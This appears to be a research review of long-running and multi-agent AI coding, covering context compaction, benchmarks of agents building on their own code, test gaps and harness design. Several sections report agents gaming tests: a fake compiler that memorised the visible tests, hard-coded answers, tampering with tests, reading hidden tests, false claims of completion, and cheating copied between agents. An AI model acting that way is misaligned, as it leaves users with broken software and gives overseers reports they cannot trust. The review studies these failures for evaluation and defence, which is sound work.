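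The evidence is mixed. Lyu and colleagues found that a single agent did as well as a team for the same money, so any saving in context gave the team no net advantage on tasks of that size. But AiScientist without its shared files still scored 4.7 points above a simpler single agent on PaperBench. Its lead agent gives specialists one stage of the research at a time, so having many agents work at once probably isn't the main reason for the higher score. The two systems also differed in other ways, though.

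### Longer windows and better models

The best evidence that the problem is shrinking comes from Salle and colleagues, who forced compaction at different points, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The GPT models averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run at the lowest setting. At the highest, they and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged two or fewer. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have context windows of about a million tokens, each scored about the same at every setting. The older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest setting and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards. With only a few tasks per benchmark and two runs of each, the study could have missed a modest effect on the newer models.

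Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* also uses the resets for Sonnet 4.5 as its example of a harness feature that can become outdated as models improve.

Salle and colleagues' second explanation for their result is that agents can recover most of what a summary loses, because the benchmarks have a fixed goal and the agent's progress stays on disk. On ProgramBench, even GPT-5.3-Codex did about equally well at every setting. A compiler project with a complete test suite has the same advantages, so forgetting may lead to repeated work more than to a worse final program.

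Agents lose instructions from people more easily. In 44 real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that summaries omitted 6.2% of requests for features but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. A team depends on the last two kinds to keep its agents out of one another's files.

Newer models still lose information in summaries. *CompAct-Bench* tested models released as late as September 2026. Under its strict conditions, summaries by the best model, Claude Opus 5, led to success in 68.5% of cases across all tasks, and the average was 56.7%. GPT-6.1 Terra, also a recent model, did not keep the plan in any of 20 runs.

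A longer context window would have prevented the loss in the Pi session, where the agent never abandoned its plan while it could see the whole history. But a longer window only extends an agent's memory of its own session. Even with an unlimited window, each of Carlini's agents would have had to learn about the other 2,000 or so sessions from the code, the tests and the notes.

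## Building on code the agent wrote itself

Earlier sessions can also leave behind poor code. It may contain unnoticed mistakes, or it may work but be so badly organised that every later change takes more effort. Either problem could slow a project down without any conflict between agents. Most of the evidence for these failures comes from benchmarks in which one agent at a time extends its own program.

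### Many steps passed, few tasks solved

Multi-step SWE, the benchmark where one agent takes the same program through 5 to 15 steps, has 69 tasks and 574 steps. The steps are large. In one, the agent has to move a Lua interpreter from version 5.3 of the language to 5.4. In about half the tasks, the agent starts with an empty folder or a bare skeleton and has to build a complete working system in the first step. For the PHP interpreter, the reference solution to that step is about 37,000 lines of C. The agent has two to four hours per step, and the next step starts from the code it leaves, even if that code didn't pass.

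Zeng and colleagues ran nine models four times on every task. A run solves its task only if every step passes.

| Model | Steps passed | Runs that solved the task | Tasks solved in at least one of four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.8% | 18.5% | 31.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.1% | 17.8% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 40.1% | 10.1% | 27.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37.7% | 10.1% | 21.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36.7% | 6.9% | 15.9% |
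| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35.8% | 6.5% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 24.4% | 4.0% | 8.7% |
| MiMo 2.6 Pro | 22.1% | 2.9% | 5.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 13.9% | 1.4% | 2.9% |

For 38 of the 69 tasks, no model found a solution in any run. Agents did best at making existing libraries faster, succeeding in 15.0% of runs, and worst at following a standard through successive versions, succeeding in 2.9%.

In one of those version tasks, agents build a tool that executes Ethereum transactions, then update it through 14 revisions of Ethereum's rules. Of 36 runs, 15 passed the first step, and 13 to 16 passed each of the next six. Only 3 to 6 passed each of the last three. By then the agents were working on code they had changed many times, but those steps also introduce new kinds of transaction and difficult cryptography. The decline could come from the code, the steps themselves, or both.

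### Why failures come in runs

Agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a passed step and 14.1% of those that followed a failed one. It is tempting to treat the difference as the cost of building on bad code, but a simple calculation shows that these averages hide something. Suppose an agent has a 40.7% chance of passing its first step and a 70.2% chance of passing each step after that, as long as it has passed so far. Its chance of solving a task of eight steps, the median length, is

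$$0.407 \times 0.702^7 \approx 0.034.$$

The actual figure, pooled over all nine models and all tasks, was 8.7%. Shorter tasks account for some of the gap, since applying the same formula to each task's real length raises the prediction to about 4.5%. The 40.7% also only approximates the first-step pass rate, because it covers the first fifth of each task's steps.

Most of the remaining gap probably comes from averaging over very different models and tasks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of the pairings of a model with a task have a 75% chance of passing any step, the other 60% have a 5% chance, and earlier steps have no effect on later ones. A step is still more likely to pass after another pass, because the earlier pass suggests that the pairing is in the stronger group. In this example, agents pass 69% of steps after a pass and 15% after a failure, almost exactly as in the benchmark.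 They also solve 4.0% of eight-step tasks, whereas multiplying the averages predicts only 2.4%. So the correlation between one step and the next could look much the same even if bad code did no harm.

The tests also link the steps, because most of the graders in Multi-step SWE re-test earlier behaviour. One unrepaired fault can therefore cause failures at step after step, even if it makes the new work no harder. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) reports separate scores for the new work in a similar benchmark. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed every test of the new requirements on 28.1% of steps, but passed all the tests from earlier steps as well on only 14.8%.

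A failed step doesn't always leave incorrect code behind. In the tasks where agents had to make libraries faster, 88.2% of failed steps produced code that gave correct output and failed only because it was slower than the reference solution.

### Starting from correct code instead

Researchers can test whether poor earlier work causes later failures by giving the same agent the same step twice, once on top of its own code and once on top of a correct version. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) explains how to use such comparisons but includes no experiments of its own. The paper notes that an agent with an 80% chance of making each of four independent repairs will complete all four only 41% of the time, even if nothing gets harder along the way. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, something else must be going wrong.

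Let $q_i$ be the agent's chance of passing step $i$ when it starts from a correct version of everything before it. Peng and colleagues compare the product of these chances with the agent's real success rate on the whole task:

$$P_{\text{expected}} = \prod_i q_i, \qquad \Gamma_H = \ln\frac{P_{\text{expected}}}{P_{\text{observed}}}.$$

The horizon residual, $\Gamma_H$, is about 1.4 in the example. A value near zero means long tasks fail more often only because they offer more chances to fail. A positive value means agents fail more often than those extra chances explain, but it doesn't show whether the cause is faulty code, a cluttered conversation or something else.

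Multi-step SWE has no runs in which agents start from correct code, and Zeng and colleagues leave those to future work. SWE-Milestone has such runs, and its agents scored less than half as well when they built on their own code as when they started from correct code. Three other benchmarks include similar comparisons.

*EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 26 programs whose requirements changed over 5 to 15 rounds. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 76.7% of rounds when it started each one from reference code, but scored 54.0% when it built on its own code from earlier rounds. Most other models lost between 22 and 40 points. However, when a model built on its own code, the attempt ended at the first failure and every later round scored zero, so the score would fall even if the earlier code did no harm.

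By a rough calculation, if Opus 4.7 passed each round 76.7% of the time regardless of what came before, a single attempt at a nine-round task would score about 33% on average. The models had four attempts, and a round counted if any attempt passed it, so the expected score would be about 69% if the attempts were independent. Attempts at the same task tend to fail in the same places, so the expected score should fall between those two figures, as the actual 54.0% does. The scoring rule could therefore explain the whole gap. Shen and colleagues put more weight on the finding that models could pass 57.0% of their failed rounds when they started from reference code, a share that rose above 80% after round twelve. That rise is also consistent with the scoring rule if the count includes rounds that no attempt reached.

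In *Beyond Isolated Tasks*, Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues (2026) built a dataset called SWE-STEPS from sequences of real pull requests to Python projects. Their setup is closer to the case of complete visible tests, because the harness ran the tests after each attempt and returned the errors to the agent, up to three times per request. On a subset of 80 requests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 53 when it started each one from human code and 35 when it continued from its own. All five models completed fewer requests when they continued from their own code, with drops of 6 to 18 requests.

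The losses were concentrated in one of the six projects, the database tool sqlglot, which contributed a quarter of the requests but 34 of the 57 that the models lost overall. The agents that continued from their own code also kept the conversation from earlier requests, and some failures came from that conversation rather than from poor code. A second model classified Sonnet's 45 failures by cause and attributed 20 to the agent working on an earlier request. In one case, the agent was supposed to fix a bug in how the data library pandas reads nested data. It saw passing test results for a feature from an earlier request, treated that feature as the current task, and wrote it again.

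*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 chains of related bugs from 54 Python projects, with nearly all chains three bugs long. Each bug went to a new agent that couldn't see the conversation from earlier bugs. The agent started from code with either the human fixes to those bugs or the model's own fixes. Averaged over seven models, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started from human fixes and 36.5% when they started from the model's own. Keeping the conversation along with the model's own fixes made almost no difference, at 36.9%.

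| Model | Earlier fixes by | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Humans | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | The model | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Humans | 60.0% | 68.0% | 72.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The model | 60.0% | 38.0% | 24.0% |

This is the best evidence that earlier work makes later work fail. The two conditions are identical for the first bug, and their results are within about a point of each other. The later bugs aren't inherently harder, since agents fixed more of them when they started from human code.

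### What kind of earlier work does the damage

When Jin and colleagues could trace a later failure to a single file, the earlier agent had left out a necessary change about nine times as often as it had made an unnecessary one. In a chain from the medical-imaging library MONAI, the human fix changed five files, but the agent changed only the two named in the bug report. A later agent edited the right file correctly, but a test still failed because the test relied on a change the first agent had left out.

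Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some later tests depend on details nobody could have inferred from the earlier bug reports, so it would be harsh to call all of these omissions poor work. An agent can fix the reported bug correctly and still leave code that differs from what the next test requires.

In their results, agents fixed every bug in 20.0% of chains when they started each bug from human code, and in 17.0% when they built on their own code. On Peng and colleagues' measure, that is a horizon residual of ln(20/17), or about 0.16. The difference is much smaller than the drop on the third bug. A chain can succeed only if all the earlier fixes passed, so this comparison measures only the harm from agent code that passed its tests. Most of the drop must therefore come from chains in which an earlier fix had failed.

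GPT-5.5's results fit this explanation. It fixed the third bug in 28.2% of chains and fixed every bug in about 23%, so it fixed the third bug after failing to fix an earlier one in only about 5% of chains.

This is fairly encouraging for a project with complete visible tests. A strict continuous integration gate would reject many of the failed fixes that caused the damage, but those bugs would stay unfixed for longer. However, chains of three bugs are too short to show whether code that passes its tests deteriorates over hundreds of changes.

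### Accepting work that looks finished

Agents in ChainSWE had little reason to look for old mistakes, because nobody told them that an earlier fix had failed. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents find such mistakes when they are given the original task. It collected programs in which one agent had declared the task finished although hidden tests still failed, and gave each program to a second agent with the original request. The second agent didn't know that the first had failed.

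The inherited programs were often nearly right. In the part of the benchmark drawn from DeepSWE, a set of feature requests for open-source projects, the median program passed 98.4% of the hidden tests. But all five models did worse when they continued from these programs than when they started from scratch. GPT-6 Sol fell from 65.6% to 33.5%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash from 72.2% to 20.0%. Of the tests that the inherited programs failed, the models passed 73 to 88% when starting from scratch but only 14 to 48% when continuing from those programs.

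Every agent inspected the inherited changes, and none discarded them. In 59 to 88% of the failed attempts, depending on the model, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start. Li and colleagues call this acceptance bias, because the agents let the existing work define what remained to be done. In one attempt, Gemini 3.8 Flash looked over an encryption feature, ran the project's own tests, which all passed, and reported that it had implemented the feature without having changed a file. When it started from scratch, the same model had passed all 11 tests that this attempt failed.

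In 11 of 30 failed attempts that Li and colleagues examined, GPT-6 Sol identified the fault and tried to repair it, but the repair failed. The first agents in this experiment used cheaper models than most of the second agents, so it doesn't show how well a model judges its own work. The hidden tests are a bigger limitation, because with a visible suite the second agent would have seen at once that the job wasn't finished.

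Agents in Multi-step SWE were also quick to stop, and they rarely ran out of time. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit. For six of the nine models, the median failed step ended with 77 to 93 minutes left. Passing and failing attempts at the same step took about the same time.

Zeng and colleagues wanted to find out why agents stopped, so they had Claude Opus 5.5 classify the final messages from 2,157 steps without telling it which steps had passed.

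| What the agent reported | Share of failed steps |
|---|---|
| The step is complete, with no fault named | 52% |
| Specific checks fail or features are missing | 26% |
| Time ran short | 3% |
| No final report | 19% |

The agents that mentioned a problem and stopped anyway had a median of 66 minutes left. Of the steps that agents reported complete without reservation, 57% had failed, compared with 65% of all steps, so these reports were only slightly informative. They were more informative from some models than from others. Of the steps Claude Opus 5.5 reported complete without reservation, 26% had failed, compared with 43% of all its steps. For Grok 4.7, the figures were 82% and 86%.

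These false reports may be honest mistakes. Many agents had passed every test they could run, and the grading tests were mostly hidden. But some had seen evidence of the fault and explained it away. An agent working on PDAL, a library for laser-scan data, got "not a number" where the documentation required zero. It accepted the result because the code inherited from the previous release did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left. Another agent reversed two arguments in an email command to match a test it had written itself, although this violated the official standard in its own folder.

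Successful runs usually checked their work against something independent. When implementing TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, Claude Opus 5.5 built a public test tool called BoGo, ran it, and fixed the bugs it exposed. A run that failed the same step had tested only against OpenSSL, an existing implementation.

### Code that works but gets harder to change

In SlopCodeBench, Orlanski and colleagues studied how well agents organise their code by having them extend their own Python programs without seeing any tests. The benchmark has 36 problems of 3 to 8 steps each, 196 steps in total, and none of the 15 models solved a whole problem.

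Their first measure, structural erosion, tracks how much of a program's complexity sits in a few overloaded functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), which is roughly the number of decisions in a function plus one. Each function has a mass,

$$\text{mass}(f) = \text{CC}(f) \times \sqrt{\text{lines of code in } f},$$

and erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one 100-line function with a complexity of 20 and ten 25-line functions with a complexity of 4. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have 20 each, so erosion is 50%. If an agent puts the next feature into the large function, bringing it to 144 lines and a complexity of 30, erosion rises to 64%.

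Erosion rose during 77% of runs. On one problem, the main function in Claude Opus 4.7's program grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps. The agent had replaced a standard tool for reading command-line options with a hand-written loop, in which each of seven options had its own nearly identical pair of branches.

The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. It rose in 75.5% of runs. Almost all the increase came from duplication, which nearly doubled.

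Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 open-source Python projects written mainly by people. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' programs, compared with 0.34 in the human ones, and verbosity averaged 0.44, compared with 0.19. Erosion rose about five times faster per step in the agents' programs than per sampled commit in the human ones, but this comparison is loose because a step adds a whole feature, while a commit may change only a few lines.

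Shastry and colleagues found a similar pattern in SWE-STEPS with a different tool, SonarQube. Gemini 3 Pro completed all seven requests for the AI library Haystack, but SonarQube's estimate of the work needed to clean up the code rose sharply towards the end. The estimate stayed near zero for the human version.

To get cleaner code, Orlanski and colleagues tried a prompt that listed wasteful and over-complicated patterns to avoid. The table compares this prompt with their ordinary one, counting a step as passed only if its own tests and those from earlier steps all pass.

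| Model | Erosion, ordinary prompt | Erosion, clean-code prompt | Steps passed, ordinary prompt | Steps passed, clean-code prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 10.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 14.8% | 9.2% |

The prompt made the code much cleaner from the first step, but in most cases quality still declined at about the usual rate. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose code improved over the course of the problems. A second prompt, which asked for a written plan before any code, reduced erosion less than the first and lowered the share of steps passed by an average of 3.6 percentage points. The two prompts together raised the cost per step by an average of 12.1%.

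Cutting erosion by a third or more didn't help agents pass more steps, as it should have if untidy structure caused many of the failures. This agrees with the ChainSWE results, where code that had passed its tests did little harm to the next fix. Neither result settles the question for longer projects. The clean-code prompt may have drawn effort away from correctness and so hidden some of its benefit, and eight steps may be too few for poor structure to do much harm.

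## Passing the tests without doing the work

Cleaner code didn't raise SlopCodeBench scores, so an agent that works only to pass the tests has little reason to write it. Such an agent also has little reason to work on anything else the tests leave out, such as speed or security. Agents can also pass by fitting their code to the test cases they can see, or by having an existing program do the work.

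The C compiler did the last of these when it called GCC for Linux's 16-bit start-up code. Carlini disclosed this, writing that "Claude simply cheats here", but a test that checks only whether the kernel boots would pass whether or not the compiler produced that code itself. Tests of correct output also don't measure speed. Even with all its optimisations on, the compiler produced less efficient code than GCC did with all of GCC's optimisations off.

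Security is harder to test because attackers look for inputs that the test writers never considered. Carlini, who used to work finding security flaws in companies' products by breaking into them, was uneasy about programmers deploying software they had never personally verified.

### The gap between visible and held-out tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how much visible tests can overstate an agent's progress. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser, about 1,500 lines in the reference version, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agent gets a specification and visible tests that each cover one feature. The held-out tests mostly combine features, as real users would. For a database, the visible tests might separately check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, while a held-out test runs a query that needs all three.

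For a program $c$, the gap is the difference between the shares of tests it passes:

$$\Delta(c) = s_{\text{visible}}(c) - s_{\text{held-out}}(c).$$

Anthropic's C compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests for SpecBench's compiler task and 83.3% of the held-out ones. It failed about 50 of the 299 held-out tests, nearly all because it accepted faulty programs. For example, it compiled a call that passed three arguments to a function that takes two. The Shape of Code review had found the same weakness. GCC's torture tests check that valid programs give the right output, so the agents had no reason to add checks for faulty programs in order to pass them.

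Zhao and colleagues call $\Delta$ the "reward hacking gap". Reward hacking means passing a test without doing the work the test is meant to measure. The name seems wrong here, because the agents had never seen SpecBench's tests. They had left out part of the language that their own tests didn't cover.

Agents that worked directly against SpecBench's visible tests did much worse on the compiler task, with a median gap of 55 points under one search method. In one run, Codex wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out tests. It later produced a fake one that had memorised the answers to the visible tests, and this passed 97% of them but none of the held-out tests. The harness kept the fake compiler because it selected the version with the highest score on the visible tests.

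Deliberate fakes were rare. More often, agents built each feature separately and the features didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, partly because its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a joined table.

The gap also widened with the size of the program. Zhao and colleagues fitted a line to the 90th percentile, the gap that only the worst tenth of runs exceed. It rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, so doubling the length adds about

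$$27 \times \log_{10} 2 \approx 8 \text{ points}.$$

Length is a rough predictor, with an $R^2$ of 0.21, which means it accounts for about a fifth of the variation.

Some of the widening may come from thinner testing. Tasks under 10,000 lines had 53 visible tests on average, or one per 100 lines, while tasks over 25,000 lines had 54, or one per 850 lines. The compiler task had only 46 visible tests, while the torture suite alone has more than 900 programs. A project with a nearly complete suite should therefore have a smaller gap than this trend suggests, though SpecBench can't show how much smaller.

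### Long tasks with guarded graders

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, June 2026) introduced 20 long tasks with graders designed to resist cheating. Eight tasks involve reproducing or extending existing software, including a C compiler and Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many computers. Five involve building working copies of products such as Slack and Excel, five are machine-learning projects, and two are optimisation problems. A human expert would need an estimated 40 to 400 hours per task, while agents had between 2 and 10 hours.

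Most tasks come with visible tests, but stricter hidden checks decide the result. Depending on the task, the hidden checks compare the program with the original, measure its speed, or have another agent use it in a browser. The browser check showed that users couldn't get past the registration window in a copy of Slack that had passed all its server tests.

Desai and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and harness, running each five times per task, for 1,300 runs. The nine models included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which have newer successors. No combination succeeded in more than 30% of its runs. The standard for success was strict. One agent stopped work on its C compiler with 778 of 780 visible tests passing, and the run counted as a failure.

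GPT-5.5 classified 526 failures from ten of the tasks. It attributed 41.6% to code that was wrong or didn't work, 31.4% to running out of time, 15.4% to cheating, 7.6% to stopping early and 4.0% mainly to poor self-checking. But it found some weakness in self-checking in 524 of the 526. That figure is less informative than it looks, because better tests could in principle have exposed almost any failed submission.

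An agent extending an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs that run in web browsers, wrote its own test loop. The loop reported 34,212 passes and no failures, but it silently accepted invalid programs that the real grader checked. Like many agents in Multi-step SWE that wrongly reported their work complete, this one had passed every test it ran.

A model also checked all 1,300 runs for cheating. Agents tried to cheat in 13.8% of runs and submitted the result in 10.2% (132 runs). The methods included hard-coding answers, using a forbidden existing program and tampering with the tests. None of those 132 runs earned credit.

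| Model | Runs | Tried to cheat | Submitted a cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 200 | 28.5% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 200 | 27.5% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100 | 16.0% | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100 | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 200 | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 100 | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 200 | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 100 | 1.0% | 0.0% |

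The harness also seems to affect cheating. Cheating accounted for 24% of GPT-5.5's classified failures in Codex and 57% in Terminus 2, an open-source harness.

Some agents cheated after giving up on doing the work honestly. After about 25 steps on Kubernetes, one decided that the real job was infeasible and began working on a way around the tests. Cheating attempts also used only 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest runs on the same task. Agents in the University College London experiments had opened hidden tests unprompted, so cheating isn't limited to this benchmark.

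Desai and colleagues did a lot of preparation to achieve the graders' perfect record. Before release, they had agents look for ways to cheat and fixed the 12 documented exploits. They treat the cheating rates they report as lower bounds, because an agent that fits its code to the visible tests without saying so may leave no trace.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

On a team, other agents may see a cheat and copy it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty visible test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified.

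When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams of 4 or 16 and could open a record of their teammates' code from the previous round. The record labelled code that passed the visible tests "accepted" and everything else "rejected". Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The record could have this effect by showing agents how to cheat or by suggesting that cheating is allowed. To separate the two, Vaid kept the cheat the same and changed its label. When the cheat was labelled as accepted, 96% of agents copied it. That fell to 68% when an extra line said that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheater. Suggesting that cheating is allowed also increased cheating when agents had no example to copy. Of 68 lone agents told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 cheated, compared with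 4 of 68 agents that saw an empty record and no such statement.

Catching cheats afterwards only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked much better if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had not been labelled in the record, compared with 82% if it had already been marked as accepted.

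Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

The rate of cheating also depends on the model. About 80% of the agents in the study ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, including all those behind the 94% figure. With GPT-5.6 Terra, one accepted cheat raised the rate from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials.

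A shared repository works much like the record in these experiments. Its main branch contains code that passed the continuous integration gate, and new agents read that code to learn the project's conventions. If the gate runs only visible tests, a cheat that passes them looks as acceptable as honest work. Other agents may copy it, or build new features on a component that only appears to work.

Starting each session afresh, as Carlini's harness did, may help a little. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%. But on a real project, the fresh agent would also find the cheating code in the repository.

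The rates on real projects are probably much lower than 94%. Agents on a team usually work on different problems, so they have less to copy directly. They can also pass a correct test honestly, whereas Vaid's agents could pass the faulty one only by cheating. He advises that the system accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before then.

### What maintainers would merge

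Even code that passes its tests, and was written without any attempt to game them, may not be good enough for a project's maintainers. In March 2026, METR published a study in which four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to SWE-bench problems. The maintainers didn't know which changes came from an AI. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of those.

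METR used that figure to correct for reviewers' differing standards. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's changes, for example, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. After this correction, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower than under automated tests, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of these were badly written, and some broke other code or didn't fix the problem.

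The study is now mainly of historical interest because its newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The agents had one attempt each and couldn't respond to comments, though human contributors usually can. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do.

In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, describes a benchmark that tries to capture maintainers' standards. More than 20 open-source developers created tasks from projects they maintain and defined what "mergeable" means in those projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The graders combine tests with a weighted list of criteria, and a solution that fails any essential criterion scores zero. A run that looked up the solution online also scores zero, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

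Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and stricter criteria than version 1.1. If a request describes a bug that also exists elsewhere, the agent should find and fix both instances. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1 and 45.5% on version 2.0, which was the highest score on that version at launch. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 at 49.1%.

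The 49.1% is an average score that includes partial credit for non-essential criteria, not the share of the model's changes that maintainers would merge. Because no solution can score above 100%, at least about half of the model's attempts must have met every essential criterion.

Human review misses problems too. In 80% of the new tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, and audits often found subtle flaws in the original changes. An auditing agent found a security vulnerability in one of them.

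### How far better tests help

Writing the missing tests would fix many of these failures. Carlini's suite could have included invalid programs, a speed requirement and a ban on calling GCC. In their own compiler task, Desai and colleagues let agents use GCC only to assemble and link. Regehr's experiment with random programs showed that better tests can also lead to better programs.

SpecBench has more direct evidence. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap on a database task fell from 35 points to 9. Careful grading also helps. Cognition reports that the first version of FrontierCode had an 81% lower false-positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro, an older benchmark.

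Held-out tests are very good at exposing crude cheats. If a program gives the wrong result on a share $f$ of inputs, the chance that it passes $k$ random held-out tests is

$$(1 - f)^k.$$

A compiler that has memorised the visible tests fails almost everything else, so a handful of held-out tests will expose it. A bug that affects one program in a thousand is much harder to find. A set of 100 tests would miss it about 90% of the time, and even 3,000 tests would miss it about 5% of the time.

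More tests don't always narrow the gap, though. Adding combined tests widened it by 25 points on SpecBench's C compiler task and barely changed it on several others. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the compiler agents struggled to meet conflicting demands in tightly connected code. If so, the agents could see what was wrong but couldn't fix it without causing other problems, much as happened late in Carlini's project.

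Held-out tests lose their value if agents see the detailed results, because the agents can then fit their code to those tests too. For a compiler, a team can avoid this by generating new random programs for each check and comparing the results with GCC's. Nobody has a similar reference for checking whether code is secure or will be easy to change.

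## Long projects that agents finished, and what their setups changed

Agents have also finished several long projects. Cursor's SQLite project is the most useful of these for studying thrashing, because Cursor ran the same task on two harnesses with the same models and time budget. In July 2026, Lin had teams of agents build the database in Rust from its 835-page manual, once with Cursor's older harness and once with a redesigned one.

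### One task, two harnesses

The hidden grading suite, sqllogictest, comes from the SQLite project and checks that different database engines return the same results for the same queries. A team's score is the share of queries its database gets right. Lin tried four setups. Two used a single model for the whole team, either GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.5. In the other two, Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Fable 5 planned, and a cheaper model, Composer 2.5, did the work.

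He gives the most detail on the two Grok 4.5 runs.

| Grok 4.5 | Older harness | Newer harness |
|---|---|---|
| Commits in the first two hours | 68,000 | About 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts | More than 70,000 in about two hours | Fewer than 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Rust packages | 54 | 9 |

On the older harness, 1,173 agents edited a single file, which accounted for about a ninth of all the conflicts. Three of the 54 packages were for SQL, the database query language, because planners had duplicated one another's work. The newer team settled on nine packages early and never added another.

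Lin paused the older Grok run before it reached two hours. At four hours, the newer harness scored between 73% and 85%, and the older one between 11% and 77%. The ranges overlap because some models did much better than others, but the newer harness scored higher with every combination of models. All four runs on the newer harness later passed the whole suite.

With Fable 5 as planner, the older harness also eventually reached 100%, but with 6.5 times as much engine code as the newer one. With Opus 4.8 as planner, the older harness reached 97% with 19,013 lines, while the newer one reached 100% with 4,645. A team that thrashes can therefore still finish if its planner is strong enough, but it may write much more code than it needs.

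### How Cursor repaired each failure

Lin describes seven problems and a remedy for each. In one, two planners with no information about each other would design the same thing in different parts of the code. Lin changed the prompts so that planners make design decisions themselves instead of delegating them, and no two branches of the plan have to decide the same question. The same rule might have helped the invoice teams at University College London, whose rounding convention was split between two agents' instructions.

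Other planners knew about each other but disagreed about the design, so they kept reversing each other's changes to the same files. Software that merges text can't resolve such disagreements, but Cursor's shared design documents help resolve them. If two documents contradict each other, another agent merges them, and references in the code show which parts the new decision affects.

For ordinary merge conflicts Cursor brought in its neutral agent. It also tried to prevent some of them by breaking up very large files, which attract many small additions from agents who aren't responsible for the file as a whole. A simple calculation shows why this helps. If $n$ agents each edit one of $m$ files at the same moment, and choose at random, the expected number of pairs in the same file is

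$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2m}.$$

If 100 agents each pick one of 50 files at random, an average of 99 pairs of agents will be working in the same file. With 500 files, the average falls to about 10. Real agents favor some files over others, so more pairs overlap in practice. Splitting a file helps only if the agents were editing different parts of it. Cursor's workers can now flag a file that has grown too large, and the system then blocks new commits to it while another agent divides it into smaller modules.

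Agents also avoided core code even when it needed to change. Lin thinks models learned this caution from working on existing projects with people around. The newer harness lets an agent make a focused change outside its own task if it leaves a comment explaining why. Everything built on the old design then stops compiling, and each agent that hits an error finds the comment and updates its own code. Unlike the broken builds that halted Cursor's browser team, these errors come with an explanation, and each agent has different code to repair.

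Cursor added several kinds of reviewer to catch mistakes before other code depended on them. Some saw a worker's full transcript, some only its output and some only the code, and some ran on different models. This variety matters because reviewers that miss the same errors add little. If three reviewers each miss 30% of errors independently, only 2.7% of errors get past all three, but if they always miss the same ones, 30% do. Lin suspects that these reviews greatly improved the quality of the runs, and he notes that a review costs much less than the work it checks.

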